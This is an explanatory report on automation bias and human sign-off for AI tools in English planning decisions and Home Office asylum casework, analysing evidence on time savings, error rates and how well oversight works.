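Most of this research used simple advice, such as a number or an instruction, but a large language model, an AI system trained on text, can write a page of reasons for its recommendation. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible rather than obvious. An officer may notice a missing score more easily than a fluent paragraph that identifies the right house but applies the wrong policy to it.

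Some early evidence comes from public services. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which caseworkers used language-model chatbots. The chatbots, when accurate, helped them answer factual questions. A caseworker applying eligibility rules is probably closer to a planning officer checking a householder application than a student pilot is. But planning also involves judgments with no agreed right answer to score against, such as whether an extension would spoil a street.

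Goulas and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to mark the exercises and found that the errors in their experiment resembled the ones it made. That makes the errors more realistic, but the teachers saw only a mark, without the explanation a language model would normally give. An explanation might have made them trust the mark more or given them something to disagree with.

Language models also make it harder to know where to look for mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call current AI systems' abilities "jagged" because the best systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An officer who skims the easy applications and saves her attention for the hard ones would therefore miss some mistakes.

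### What could reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. People in the simulator did worse with a failing aid than with no aid, while the Dutch officials and the cadets treated a machine's advice much like a person's. The same planning officer could do both. The Greek teachers are the exception, because they treated identical advice differently depending on its source, but only when the advice was harsh.

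*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that the type of task and the level of automation also indicate whether people will lean towards automation bias or algorithm aversion. For example, an officer can check in a minute whether a house is in a conservation area, but she has no similar way to check a traffic forecast. She may accept the forecast because she cannot test it, or reject it because it conflicts with what she sees on her way to work.

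Knowing a subject may protect people from a machine's bad advice less than practice at checking such advice does. Earlier research described in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people tend to follow a machine when they trust it more than themselves, so expertise should help. The cadets fit this account, but the teachers fit it less well, because they were professionals doing a familiar job with the answers supplied. An officer with twenty years' experience of loft conversions might still have little practice at spotting what a language model leaves out.

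The students in the simulator had to steer throughout, while the Dutch officials and Greek teachers in the paper exercises could give a single case their full attention. The workload in a busy planning office falls somewhere in between, which is one reason to expect its staff to miss more errors than the teachers did, although the evidence on time pressure itself is mixed.

None of these experiments had serious stakes. The teachers earned half a euro for charity, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. Real consequences might make people more careful, but they might also make agreeing with the system more attractive, because an officer who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone. These studies can't show which effect is stronger.

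Habit could matter more than any of this, but an hour-long experiment can hardly measure it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 300 correct recommendations in a row can reasonably conclude that checking is rarely worth the effort.

### A thousand planning applications

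In an invented example of how automation bias affects the total number of mistakes, a council's officers decide 1,000 applications a year and get 60 wrong. The council then buys a tool that recommends a decision on each application. The officers catch 40% of the tool's mistakes but wrongly override 2% of its correct recommendations.

| | No tool | Tool wrong on 5% | Tool wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
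| Mistakes by the tool | – | 50 | 100 |
| Of these, mistakes the officers miss | – | 30 | 60 |
| Correct answers the officers override | – | 19 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 49 | 78 |

If e is the tool's error rate, the council breaks even when

1,000 × (0.6e + 0.02 × (1 − e)) = 60

which gives an error rate of about 6.9%. Below that, the council makes fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

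Automation bias is strong in this example even when the tool reduces total errors. If the 50 applications that the better tool gets wrong are no harder than average, officers working alone would have got about three of them wrong. With the tool, they get 30 wrong. A psychologist who tested the officers on only those 50 applications would correctly find a serious bias. But on the other 950, wrong decisions fall from 57 to 19. The tool causes 27 errors and prevents 38, so the council makes 11 fewer errors overall.

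The officers' checking barely reduces the number of errors here. The tool alone would have made 50 mistakes, and with the officers the total is 49, because they fix 20 and introduce 19 new ones. The result was similar in the simulator, where the aid was right on 88% of events and the students who used it were right on 88.7%.

If a well-publicised mistake made officers more averse to the tool, so that they overrode 5% of its correct answers instead of 2%, wrong decisions would rise from 49 to about 78. Doubling the tool's error rate would have the same effect.

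A more accurate tool can also lead to worse decisions if people check it less carefully. Suppose an update cuts the tool's error rate from 5% to 4%, and the officers, seeing fewer mistakes, now catch only 20% of them. They miss 32 mistakes and override 19 correct answers, so the total number of wrong decisions rises from 49 to 51. The supplier could truthfully report that the tool became more accurate in a year when the council's decisions got slightly worse.

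### Sixty scattered errors or thirty shared ones

Counting errors gives each one equal weight, but the 30 that the officers miss may share a cause. Beck and colleagues cite research on text labelling that found people's errors are fairly random when they work alone and more systematic when they correct a machine's suggestions.

Suppose the tool uses an old flood map, and most of the 30 missed mistakes are approvals for houses on the same low-lying land. One extra house might make little difference to a flood, but together they could push water into streets that used to stay dry, and the emergency services would have to reach all the houses on the same night. The 60 errors the council made before might have done less damage in total because they were of different kinds and in different places.

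Shared errors also get past a second check more easily. Suppose a second, equally accurate officer reviews every decision, and the two always reach the right answer when they disagree. Without the tool, both get the same application wrong only about four times in 1,000, if their mistakes are independent. With the tool, the second officer sees the same recommendation and misses 60% of the 30 mistakes the first missed, so about 18 wrong decisions remain. The tool reduced errors when one person checked each application, but when two people check, it leaves more than four times as many errors as there would be without it. Real officers find some of the same applications difficult, so the figure of four is too low, but that overlap would have to be very large to close the gap.

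An auditor who measured quality by how often officers agree with each other could easily miss this. The tool would seem to have improved quality, because officers who make the same mistakes agree more often. Beck and colleagues raise this problem with studies that judge labels by the agreement among reviewers who saw the same suggestions.

A council can fix shared errors together, whereas 60 unrelated lapses have no single remedy. Once somebody discovers the old flood map, the council can replace it and recheck every application it affected, although some of the houses may already have been built.

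## What AI advice do planners get now, and how has it been tested?

English councils are now testing PlanAssist (earlier called Augmented Planning Decisions), a tool much like the invented one that relied on an old flood map. It reads a planning application, drafts the officer's report and recommends a decision. It is for householder applications, such as loft conversions and extensions, which make up nearly 70% of planning applications in England.

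Google Cloud won the contract in February 2026 and is developing the tool with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty. The government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* puts the contract at £8.2 million. Osley's (2026) Camden New Journal report, *AI planning tool had ‘personality’ bent on rejecting applications*, gives £6.9 million. Value added tax would explain most of the difference.

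The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is paying for the work. According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), every bidder had to build a working prototype, and planners helped judge them. Testing began in May 2026 with three volunteer councils: Barnet and Camden in London, and largely rural Dorset.

### From an application to a draft report

*Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes four jobs the tool does. It gathers the key facts about the site onto one screen and flags missing information. It finds the national and local policies that apply, assesses whether the proposal complies with them and cites the passages it relied on. It summarises letters from neighbours and other consultees. Then it drafts the report, with reasons and proposed conditions.

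Suppose a homeowner applies to build a four-metre extension behind a terraced house. The tool might flag that a side drawing is missing, find the council's policy on daylight, report that the neighbour objects to losing light, and draft an approval on condition that the bricks match. The recommendation is always to accept, accept with conditions or decline, according to *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* (Maltby and Leow, 2026). The officer can open each step to see what information the tool used, and change or overrule the result.

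Larter and Thacker say that officers review every line. The citations should make some of this quick, because an officer can open the daylight policy and check whether the draft quotes it correctly. They help much less when the tool misses a policy, because there is no citation to open. To catch that mistake, the officer has to know the policies well enough to notice the gap, or search for them herself, which is some of the work the tool is supposed to save.

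### What the 58% measures

At the end of October 2026, the government announced that the tool had cut officers' time on "key tasks" by 58%, Osley reports. The tool would expand to 15 councils, including Westminster and Lambeth, and be offered to every council in England by the end of 2027. Larter and Thacker describe the result as a cut of "up to 58%" in householder assessment times. "Up to" suggests that 58% was the best result and the average was lower.

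Neither description makes clear which tasks were timed, how many applications the officers handled, or whether the time included checking the draft properly. The applications may also not have been live. In October, Camden said in reply to a freedom of information request that its officers had not used the tool on any live Camden application. According to Osley, the council had instead given the developers about 100 householder cases it had already decided, to help them build the tool. Camden expects to use PlanAssist on live cases in a later phase, but has no date for this. Its reply doesn't cover Barnet or Dorset.

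The 58% time saving also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. The developers may have measured that separately, and may have planted errors in some drafts to see whether officers caught them, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did either. Time saved can't replace these tests, because an officer can also save time by checking less. Suppose an assessment used to take five hours. A 58% cut leaves 126 minutes, of which a careful officer might spend 90 checking the draft. If she stopped checking, the assessment would take 36 minutes and the saving would rise to 88%.

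The government's aim is to cut the wait for a typical householder decision from eight weeks to four, and saving officers' time does not shorten the wait by the same proportion. An application spends most of those eight weeks in a queue or waiting for other people to reply. A separate pilot in Milton Keynes shows the difference. The council tested a tool from the company Valon for validation, which in planning offices means checking that an application is complete before anyone assesses it. Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon* reports that officers said they validated applications 60–80% faster. The planning register shows smaller changes:

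| Average time | Before | During the pilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt to validation | 15.8 days | 7.6 days | −52% |
| Validation to decision | 53.1 days | 43.2 days | −19% |
| Both stages | 68.9 days | 50.8 days | −26% |

More than half of the 18 days saved came after validation, when the tool was no longer involved. Officers may have used the hours it freed to decide cases sooner, or other changes at the council, such as in staffing or the number of applications, may explain the saving. A comparison with similar councils that had no tool would help to separate these explanations. Milton Keynes also calculated that it could free about 1,360 officer hours a year, but it assumed 80%, the top of the range that officers reported. At 60%, the figure would be 1,020 hours.

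The timetable for PlanAssist leaves little time for a longer test. In June, MHCLG planned to test it in nine more councils for 12 months, and said that any national rollout in 2027 would depend on the evidence. If the larger trial still lasts a year, it will end shortly before the government's promised deadline for offering the tool to everyone.

### Past decisions as the answer key

A developer can test the tool on Camden council's 100 decided applications by running it on the original documents and comparing its recommendations with the officers' decisions. But this measures agreement with the officers, who sometimes make mistakes.

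Suppose the officers got six of the 100 wrong, and the developer compares three tools:

| | Matches the officers | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A is always right | 94 | 100 |
| Tool B repeats the officers' six mistakes and makes six of its own | 94 | 88 |
| Tool C copies the officers exactly | 100 | 94 |

The test gives the top score to a tool that repeats every mistake the officers made, so its scores can't be used to distinguish the best tool from the worst. A tool built to match the officers' decisions could also repeat an old bias in future decisions, as patrol forecasts can when they rely on where the police looked before.

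A program could also score highly by approving everything. If the officers approved 90 of the 100 applications, it would match them 90% of the time. The developer should therefore report the match rate separately for approvals and refusals, although ten refusals are too few to give a reliable rate.

The developer could use the 100 cases to adjust the tool, to test it, or both. If the developer adjusts the tool until it matches those cases, a proper test needs new ones. Even cases set aside for testing may not be new to a language model, because councils publish their decisions online and the web pages used to train the model may include some of them.

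In England, an applicant can appeal against a refusal, but a neighbour has no right to appeal against an approval. A planning inspector may therefore overturn a wrongly refused loft conversion, but a wrongly approved one usually stays on record as correct.

To produce a better answer key, several officers could decide the same cases without seeing the original decisions or each other's answers, then discuss the cases they disagree about. This would take more work than using the old decisions, but 100 householder cases are not many. It would also show how often competent officers disagree, and so how much agreement anyone can reasonably expect from a tool.

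The records are harder to use when a developer needs files from more than one council. Badii, Datta and Kulka (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications*, examined about 19 million applications from 400 authorities. They found that labels varied between councils, over time and between the staff who entered them. Of 4.7 million application descriptions that seemed to propose new housing, only 2.3 million proposed new and distinct homes. The researchers sorted the records using language models and thousands of hours of checking by hand.

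Even the number of applications a year is unclear. The June press release gives about 350,000 for England, while MHCLG's *Data-driven development management* (2026) gives more than 500,000, perhaps because it counts more types of application. That November post announced a consultation on England's first mandatory data standard for applications. A standard would make cases from different councils easier to compare but would not show which of the old decisions were right.

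### A tool that looked for reasons to refuse

Some of the most specific public criticism of such a tool is about one that may have no connection to PlanAssist's makers. In October 2026 Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, gave evidence to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. He said he had advised a Californian company that was bidding for the government's contract. He said the company had run three or four applications through its system, using data he thought came from Islington and Camden.

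Kiely told the Assembly that when he managed planners, he could tell which officer had written a report, and that this system had a recognisable personality too. He said it looked for a problem and, once it found one, treated it as grounds for refusal. He raised this with the company, and Osley reports that the answer was "Oh, it will learn." Kiely did not name the company or suggest that its system became PlanAssist.

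Three or four applications are too few to show how often the system would refuse, and it was a prototype. But Kiely praised Extract, another of the government's AI products, in the June press release, so he does not oppose such tools in general. He noticed a pattern of reasoning, which an experienced planner could plausibly see in a few reports.

A simple calculation shows how a fairly accurate system could behave like this. Suppose it checks each application against 30 policies and wrongly finds a conflict with any one of them 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false conflict is:

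1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A system that treated any conflict as grounds for refusal would therefore refuse almost half of the applications that comply with every policy, even though each of its checks is 98% accurate. An officer is less likely to do this, because she also asks whether a conflict is serious enough to outweigh the benefits of the extension.

The company's answer was of little use unless it also explained what the system would learn from. If the developers tuned it to match past decisions, it might refuse about the right number of applications but still refuse the wrong ones. If they relied on officers' corrections, it would learn only from the mistakes officers caught. The Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague, so officers might also let a harsh system's mistakes through, though nobody has tested planners in the same way.

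### Turning old maps into data

Extract, a narrower tool than PlanAssist, turns old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into digital data. It has been free to every English council since June, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026). The first aim is to publish three national datasets: conservation areas, protected trees, and Article 4 directions, which remove the right to make certain changes to a building without applying for permission.

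After trials in more than 20 councils, the government expects Extract to save the average council about 255 of more than 500 hours of work. The press release also says that Extract will "slash" the estimated 250,000 hours a year that officers spend checking old documents. Saving 255 hours at each of the 317 councils would save about 81,000 hours in total, roughly a third of the 250,000.

These are also estimates of time, but accuracy is easier to test here than for PlanAssist because someone can lay the new map over the old one. A council could do this for a random sample of its documents before publishing the data.

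Errors in Extract could matter more once other tools rely on its data. Suppose it draws the edge of a conservation area along the wrong side of a street, leaving out 40 houses. If PlanAssist uses that map, it will report no conservation constraint whenever one of their owners applies for an extension. An officer who checks the evidence will see the same wrong map, which will seem to confirm the recommendation. She would find the mistake only by checking the original document, so councils should keep a link from each boundary to the scan it came from.

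### Summaries of what the public said

Councils also use AI to summarise what people say about local plans, the documents that set out where development can go. Researchers at the University of Liverpool developed one such tool, PlanAI, with the shared planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, and tried it on three live consultations. The University of Liverpool's *Researchers harness the power of AI to transform planning consultations* reports that PlanAI summarised every response and produced an overall report in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours for human planners.

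That is a cut of almost 99%, but it compares the computer's running time with people's working time. Five more authorities then tested the tool and got efficiency gains of around 90%, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). The ministry warns that this figure covers only part of the process. Some authorities took two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. If the tool cuts reading time from 100 hours to 10 but adds 60 hours of data preparation, the total time falls by 30%.

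Greenwich, in London, had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 people and revise its plan. During the test, its planners also found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies, and that overlapping policies made this worse. An officer revising a policy may never see a comment that was misfiled under another.

Some of the tool's thematic reports initially did not distinguish issues raised by many people from issues raised by few. A report that gives one line to a complaint from 400 residents and one line to a complaint from three makes them look equally common, even though MHCLG calls the tool's output an impartial account that does not weigh people's views. Officers need to see both how many people raised an issue and what they said, since one letter pointing out that a site floods may matter more than 400 about the view.

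According to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), the Cambridge planners' tool summarised each comment as someone submitted it, and that person could then correct the summary. This is a good check because the writer knows better than any officer what the comment meant. If the councils recorded how often people made corrections, they would have an easy way to measure the tool's accuracy, although many people would probably accept a summary without reading it closely. The councils also let people opt out of AI summaries, and about 5% did so in their most recent local plan consultation.

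### Objections written by machine

AI now writes some of the letters these tools summarise, and a resident can pay £99 for a generated objection. Nissa Shahid of the engineering firm Arup told the London Assembly that residents used to flood planning departments with copies of a template letter and now flood them with AI-generated ones. She said impressive-looking submissions often had little substance, and that planning lawyers describe finding invented material in them. Kiely asked two chatbots to object to a house at the end of a neighbour's garden, and each produced four or five pages that sounded good but were "complete rubbish".

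AI can write 200 objections that all look different, which makes them harder to spot than identical template letters. A tool that counts how many people raised an issue could therefore count one objector 200 times. Chris de Gruben of the consultancy Artefact told the Assembly that he could build AI agents that invent people and submit comments in their names.

A summary can also make a bad objection look better. An officer who reads all five pages may notice that the objection cites a court case that doesn't exist or a policy from another council. If those pages are summarised as "the proposal conflicts with policy on back-garden development", the officer won't see these signs that the writer made it up.

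Andrew Boff, an Assembly member, was less worried. He pointed out that councils have always dealt with petitions, and asked whether worrying about this was like complaining about the weather. AI may help residents with real concerns who struggle to write formal English or can't pay a planning consultant. Lauren Andres, a professor of planning at University College London, warned that the advantage could instead go to people with better technology and skills, who might learn to influence the algorithm.

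Developers may be able to do something similar. De Gruben said his firm had built a virtual planning committee for every council, including simulated councillors with known interests such as cycling or green space, so that a developer could test a scheme before submitting it. He gave no evidence that these simulations predict real votes. But if every council used the same tool to assess extensions, architects would soon learn which descriptions led to better assessments, and wording that helped an application in Dorset would probably help one in Barnet too.

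The London Assembly's Planning and Regeneration Committee set out its inquiry in *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026) and held the hearing with Kiely in October. It planned to question City Hall's chief digital officer and planners from Barnet, Lambeth, Ealing and Greenwich in late November. Barnet's planners should be able to explain what officers there did with PlanAssist, including whether they used it on live applications. The Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) confirmed on 25 November that the investigation would continue.

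### How this advice differs from a traffic model

The model for the Oxfordshire road scheme produced traffic flows and delays, and people had to write the argument for or against the road. PlanAssist also drafts the argument. This gives an officer more to check, because she can disagree with a written reason in a way she can't with a bare score.

However, the reasons the tool gives may not explain its recommendation. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so a sensible paragraph about daylight does not prove that daylight led the tool to recommend refusal. Larter and Thacker say that the prototype records its work at every step to create an audit trail. That trail can show which documents the tool opened and what it wrote about them, which would help someone investigate a mistake. An overseer could test whether daylight mattered by shortening the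 extension in the drawings and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

The number of decisions is also very different. The Oxfordshire model supported one scheme, and a public inquiry spent 21 days on it. If householder applications are 70% of 350,000 a year, they number roughly 245,000, and a loft conversion will not get a public inquiry. Most of these decisions are small, but together they affect many homes.

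If councils across the country used the same tool, a rare error could affect hundreds of people without any council noticing a pattern. Suppose PlanAssist misreads drawings that give measurements in feet, causing a wrong recommendation in one householder application in 1,000. The average council decides about 770 such applications a year, so it would see the error less than once a year, and its officers would probably treat it as a one-off. There would be about 245 cases a year nationally. Someone would have to collect officers' corrections from many councils to see that the errors had the same cause.

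A national tool has an advantage because its developer could fix the fault for every council at once. But an update could also introduce a new fault for all of them, so each new version needs testing before councils get it.

Private suppliers may reach a similar scale elsewhere. In Australia, ReadyTech's *Planner Assist* offers councils automated document checks, draft reports and draft requests for missing information. It is an add-on to ReadyTech's wider council software, which the company says more than 300 councils use. That number doesn't show how many have bought the planning tool. ReadyTech's page is also an advertisement, so it is evidence that such products are on sale but not that they work.

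### What the tools could improve

Delays are the government's main argument for PlanAssist, and they do harm. In a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects in late 2025, 80% of practices reported significant delays to projects because of planning backlogs, and more than 10% had abandoned projects. Many of those projects were probably larger than a loft conversion, and PlanAssist would help these larger projects only indirectly, by giving planners more time for complicated cases.

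If a householder application takes five hours of an officer's time and the tool really saves 58% of that, a council with 770 applications a year would save about 2,200 hours, which is more than one full-time officer works in a year. Without AI drafts, a council that can't recruit enough planners may have to rush reports or make applicants wait longer. But councils could also use the tool as a reason to employ fewer people. Benali Hamdache, an Assembly member and Islington councillor, said he had asked Islington's planners how they would spend extra income from higher fees, and was told "technology rather than people".

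The tools could also make decisions more consistent. Kiely could recognise his officers' reports because each officer had habits, and some of those habits presumably affected the results. If one officer refuses 5% of extensions and a stricter colleague refuses 15% of very similar ones, a homeowner is three times as likely to be refused by the stricter officer, which is unfair even if both are conscientious. A shared first draft would probably bring their refusal rates closer together.

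The tool would bring both planners closer to its standard, which might be too strict or too lenient. Their refusal rates would then look similar, so a manager would need some cases decided without the tool to see whether it had made both planners too strict.

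## Does human sign-off protect a decision, and what makes it stronger?

The British government's main assurance about PlanAssist is that a planning officer still makes the decision. Other governments say much the same about algorithms that help set bail, assess benefit claims or screen reports of child neglect. Human sign-off protects a decision only if the person signing can spot a bad recommendation and feels free to reject it.

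### The case against relying on a signature

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. The weakest only restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials can overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

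Green argues that most people can't do what these rules expect of them. In London, police judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges have made the opposite mistake, often overriding advice to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training may not solve the problem. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

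Green also thinks these rules do harm. An agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to fix or reject, because the person overseeing it will supposedly catch the errors. When someone is hurt, the overseer gets the blame instead of the managers who bought the tool. Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes. Likewise, a council shouldn't credit PlanAssist with better decisions if the tool only saves time. If it changes decisions, someone has to check whether they improved.

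The evidence is a little less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. A judge who rejects a low risk score isn't always wrong either, because pretrial tools leave out some of what judges must consider. These omissions can't easily explain why Black defendants fared worse than others with the same scores.

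The usual reply to Green is that taking people out of decisions would be worse, and he agrees. General rules fit some cases badly, and somebody has to notice. An officer who visits a house might find that the neighbour is confined to bed in a room lit only by a side window, which the drawings don't show. An applicant who appeals needs reasons that a person will defend, and councillors need someone to question. Indiana lost some of this when it replaced benefits caseworkers' interviews with online forms and a call centre. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, reports that denials rose by 50% and that many of the remaining staff, left to correct the mistakes, burned out and quit. The state changed several things at once, so the missing interviews may explain only part of the rise.

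An officer can provide these benefits without being more accurate than the tool, but only if she has looked at the case, and a signature alone doesn't show that she has.

Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. These requirements could delay a tool that would do better than overworked officers, and a small council might struggle to produce the evidence. But for a national tool like PlanAssist, the ministry could do most of this work once for all councils.

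### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, already has a similar kind of tool in general use. Since April 2026, its asylum caseworkers have had AI summaries of interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. A second tool, in full use since July 2025, answers their questions about conditions in claimants' countries. Both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the campaign group Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. An asylum decision matters far more than a loft conversion, but the caseworker, much like a planning officer, reads an AI's account of the evidence and then signs the decision.

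The Home Office tested the summaries in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases that staff logged with the tool and 95 without it. Staff who had summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32%, and sampled decisions from the two groups were of similar quality.

That result is weak evidence of how caseworkers cope with bad summaries, because technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot was also small. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 cases and found a fault in one in ten, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about seven percentage points either way. The interviewed caseworkers did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of that. Green cites experiments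 in which decision-makers unknowingly gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised.

After the national rollout, specialists stopped reading every summary. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, which Open Rights Group puts at 0.3% of the total. The department hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If many of those cases had no summary, the true share is higher.

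The failure rate is more worrying than the share of summaries sampled. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate that rate to within about six percentage points, whether the tool wrote 10,000 summaries or 70,000. Of the 203, 45 failed, or 22%. Specialists then rechecked 56 that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30 of them, which is 15% of the original sample. If the sample was representative and all 70,000 cases had a summary, about 10,000 summaries were unfit for use, and for nearly all of them only the caseworker was in a position to notice.

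The test results don't show whether the Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews has got worse since its pilot. Open Rights Group says the tool is doing worse than the 9% in the pilot, but the two tests used different criteria. Under the newer marking form, described in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if it is no use for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The form also has a question on whether the summary missed the most important facts, but a bad score on that question cannot fail the summary. The pilot removed summaries for missing information, so the new test is softer on omissions and perhaps harder on summaries that are accurate but unhelpful.

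Omissions are the hardest errors for a caseworker to catch. Suppose a woman mentions late in her interview that police came looking for her at her sister's house, and the summary leaves it out. Every sentence in the summary is true, so nothing looks suspicious. The woman would spot the gap at once, but Open Rights Group says applicants cannot see or correct these summaries. The Cambridge planners let people correct the AI's summary of their own comments, an easy check that the asylum system lacks.

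The department gave its defence before these findings came out. In *Asylum*, a written answer in April, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document, and staff can report errors to an inbox. In another answer, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department said it had trained all caseworkers to use the policy search tool and logged every question they put to it.

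Reading all the evidence is a good safeguard if caseworkers have time to do it properly. But the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, which took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Illingworth argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the record. This goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and caseworkers in the pilot said the summaries refreshed their memories. The department could get a better idea of whether caseworkers still read the transcripts by recording how much of each one they open, and for how long.

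The inbox received seven reports in four months. If there really were about 10,000 unfit summaries, caseworkers reported fewer than one in a thousand. Some probably noticed a bad summary and read the transcript instead without telling anyone, so the low number doesn't prove that they were fooled. But managers can't use the inbox to judge how often the tool fails.

The department has given outsiders little other information. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing the policy search tool, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. She also said that claimants "are not specifically told" when AI has played a part. According to Illingworth, the department's reason for having no independent audit is that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", but that is a stronger reason to have an audit than not to. In June, the Information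 Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department was entitled to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots.

There is also little sign of faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculated that the department made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing or harder cases could explain this, so it doesn't prove that the tools slowed decisions.

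### How checking becomes approving

The simplest reason human sign-off can fail to protect a decision is lack of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many of them tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops involved only four groups of three people and show how overseers experience the job, not how many errors each approach catches.

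Faas and colleagues also say an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own state (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. A planning officer with eight reports due on Friday has the legal power and probably the knowledge, but by Thursday afternoon she may be exhausted and unmotivated.

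Managers can make this worse by treating the time a tool saves as time for more work. In a survey cited by the Roosevelt Institute, more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way, while their bosses expected them to produce more. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that deferring to a system becomes rational when an official loses more than she gains by questioning it. His own research linked tools that give direct answers to growing reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

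People also lose skills they rarely use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and repeatedly request permission. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. PlanAssist requires fewer approvals, but an officer who mostly edits drafts will get less practice at finding the relevant policies herself, which is how she would notice that a draft had left one out.

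New staff may never learn to work without the tool. Electronic Immigration Network reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only a third of today's caseworkers would remain in two years. The real share should be higher because most of those who leave are recent recruits, but many of their replacements will have learned the job with a summary already on the screen. Inspectors had also found compressed training and a management focus on productivity.

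Fear of blame pushes in the same direction. Suppose an officer expects three times as much trouble for wrongly overriding the tool as for wrongly agreeing with it. If p is the chance that the tool is wrong, overriding is the safer choice for her only when

p > 3 × (1 − p)

which means p has to be above 75%. She would knowingly approve a recommendation that she thought was 70% likely to be wrong. A manager could change this without touching the software, by asking for reasons when officers agree with the tool as well as when they don't.

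### What the law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the most explicit duty. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak defence if people still show the bias when explicitly told to check.

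These duties haven't started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes examining asylum claims and deciding who gets public benefits, but it doesn't mention planning permission, so a tool that drafts reports on house extensions probably falls outside it. The Act doesn't bind English councils, though a company that sells the same product in Europe may have to comply there.

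In England, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council pass a decision to a committee or an officer. It doesn't mention software, so a person has to decide each application. National rules that took effect in October 2026 settle which applications go to officers. Neither the Act nor the rules set a minimum for how carefully the person must look at an application. A neighbour who wants to overturn an approval has to show a legal error, such as the officer ignoring a relevant policy.

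Data protection law comes closer to the problem, because it restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Some official guidance, including the British regulator's, warns that a decision may count as automated if people agree with the system too often. But how often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how carefully they review its decisions. If a tool is right 95% of the time, an officer who judges every case correctly agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100, and so does an officer who reads nothing and overrides five at random.

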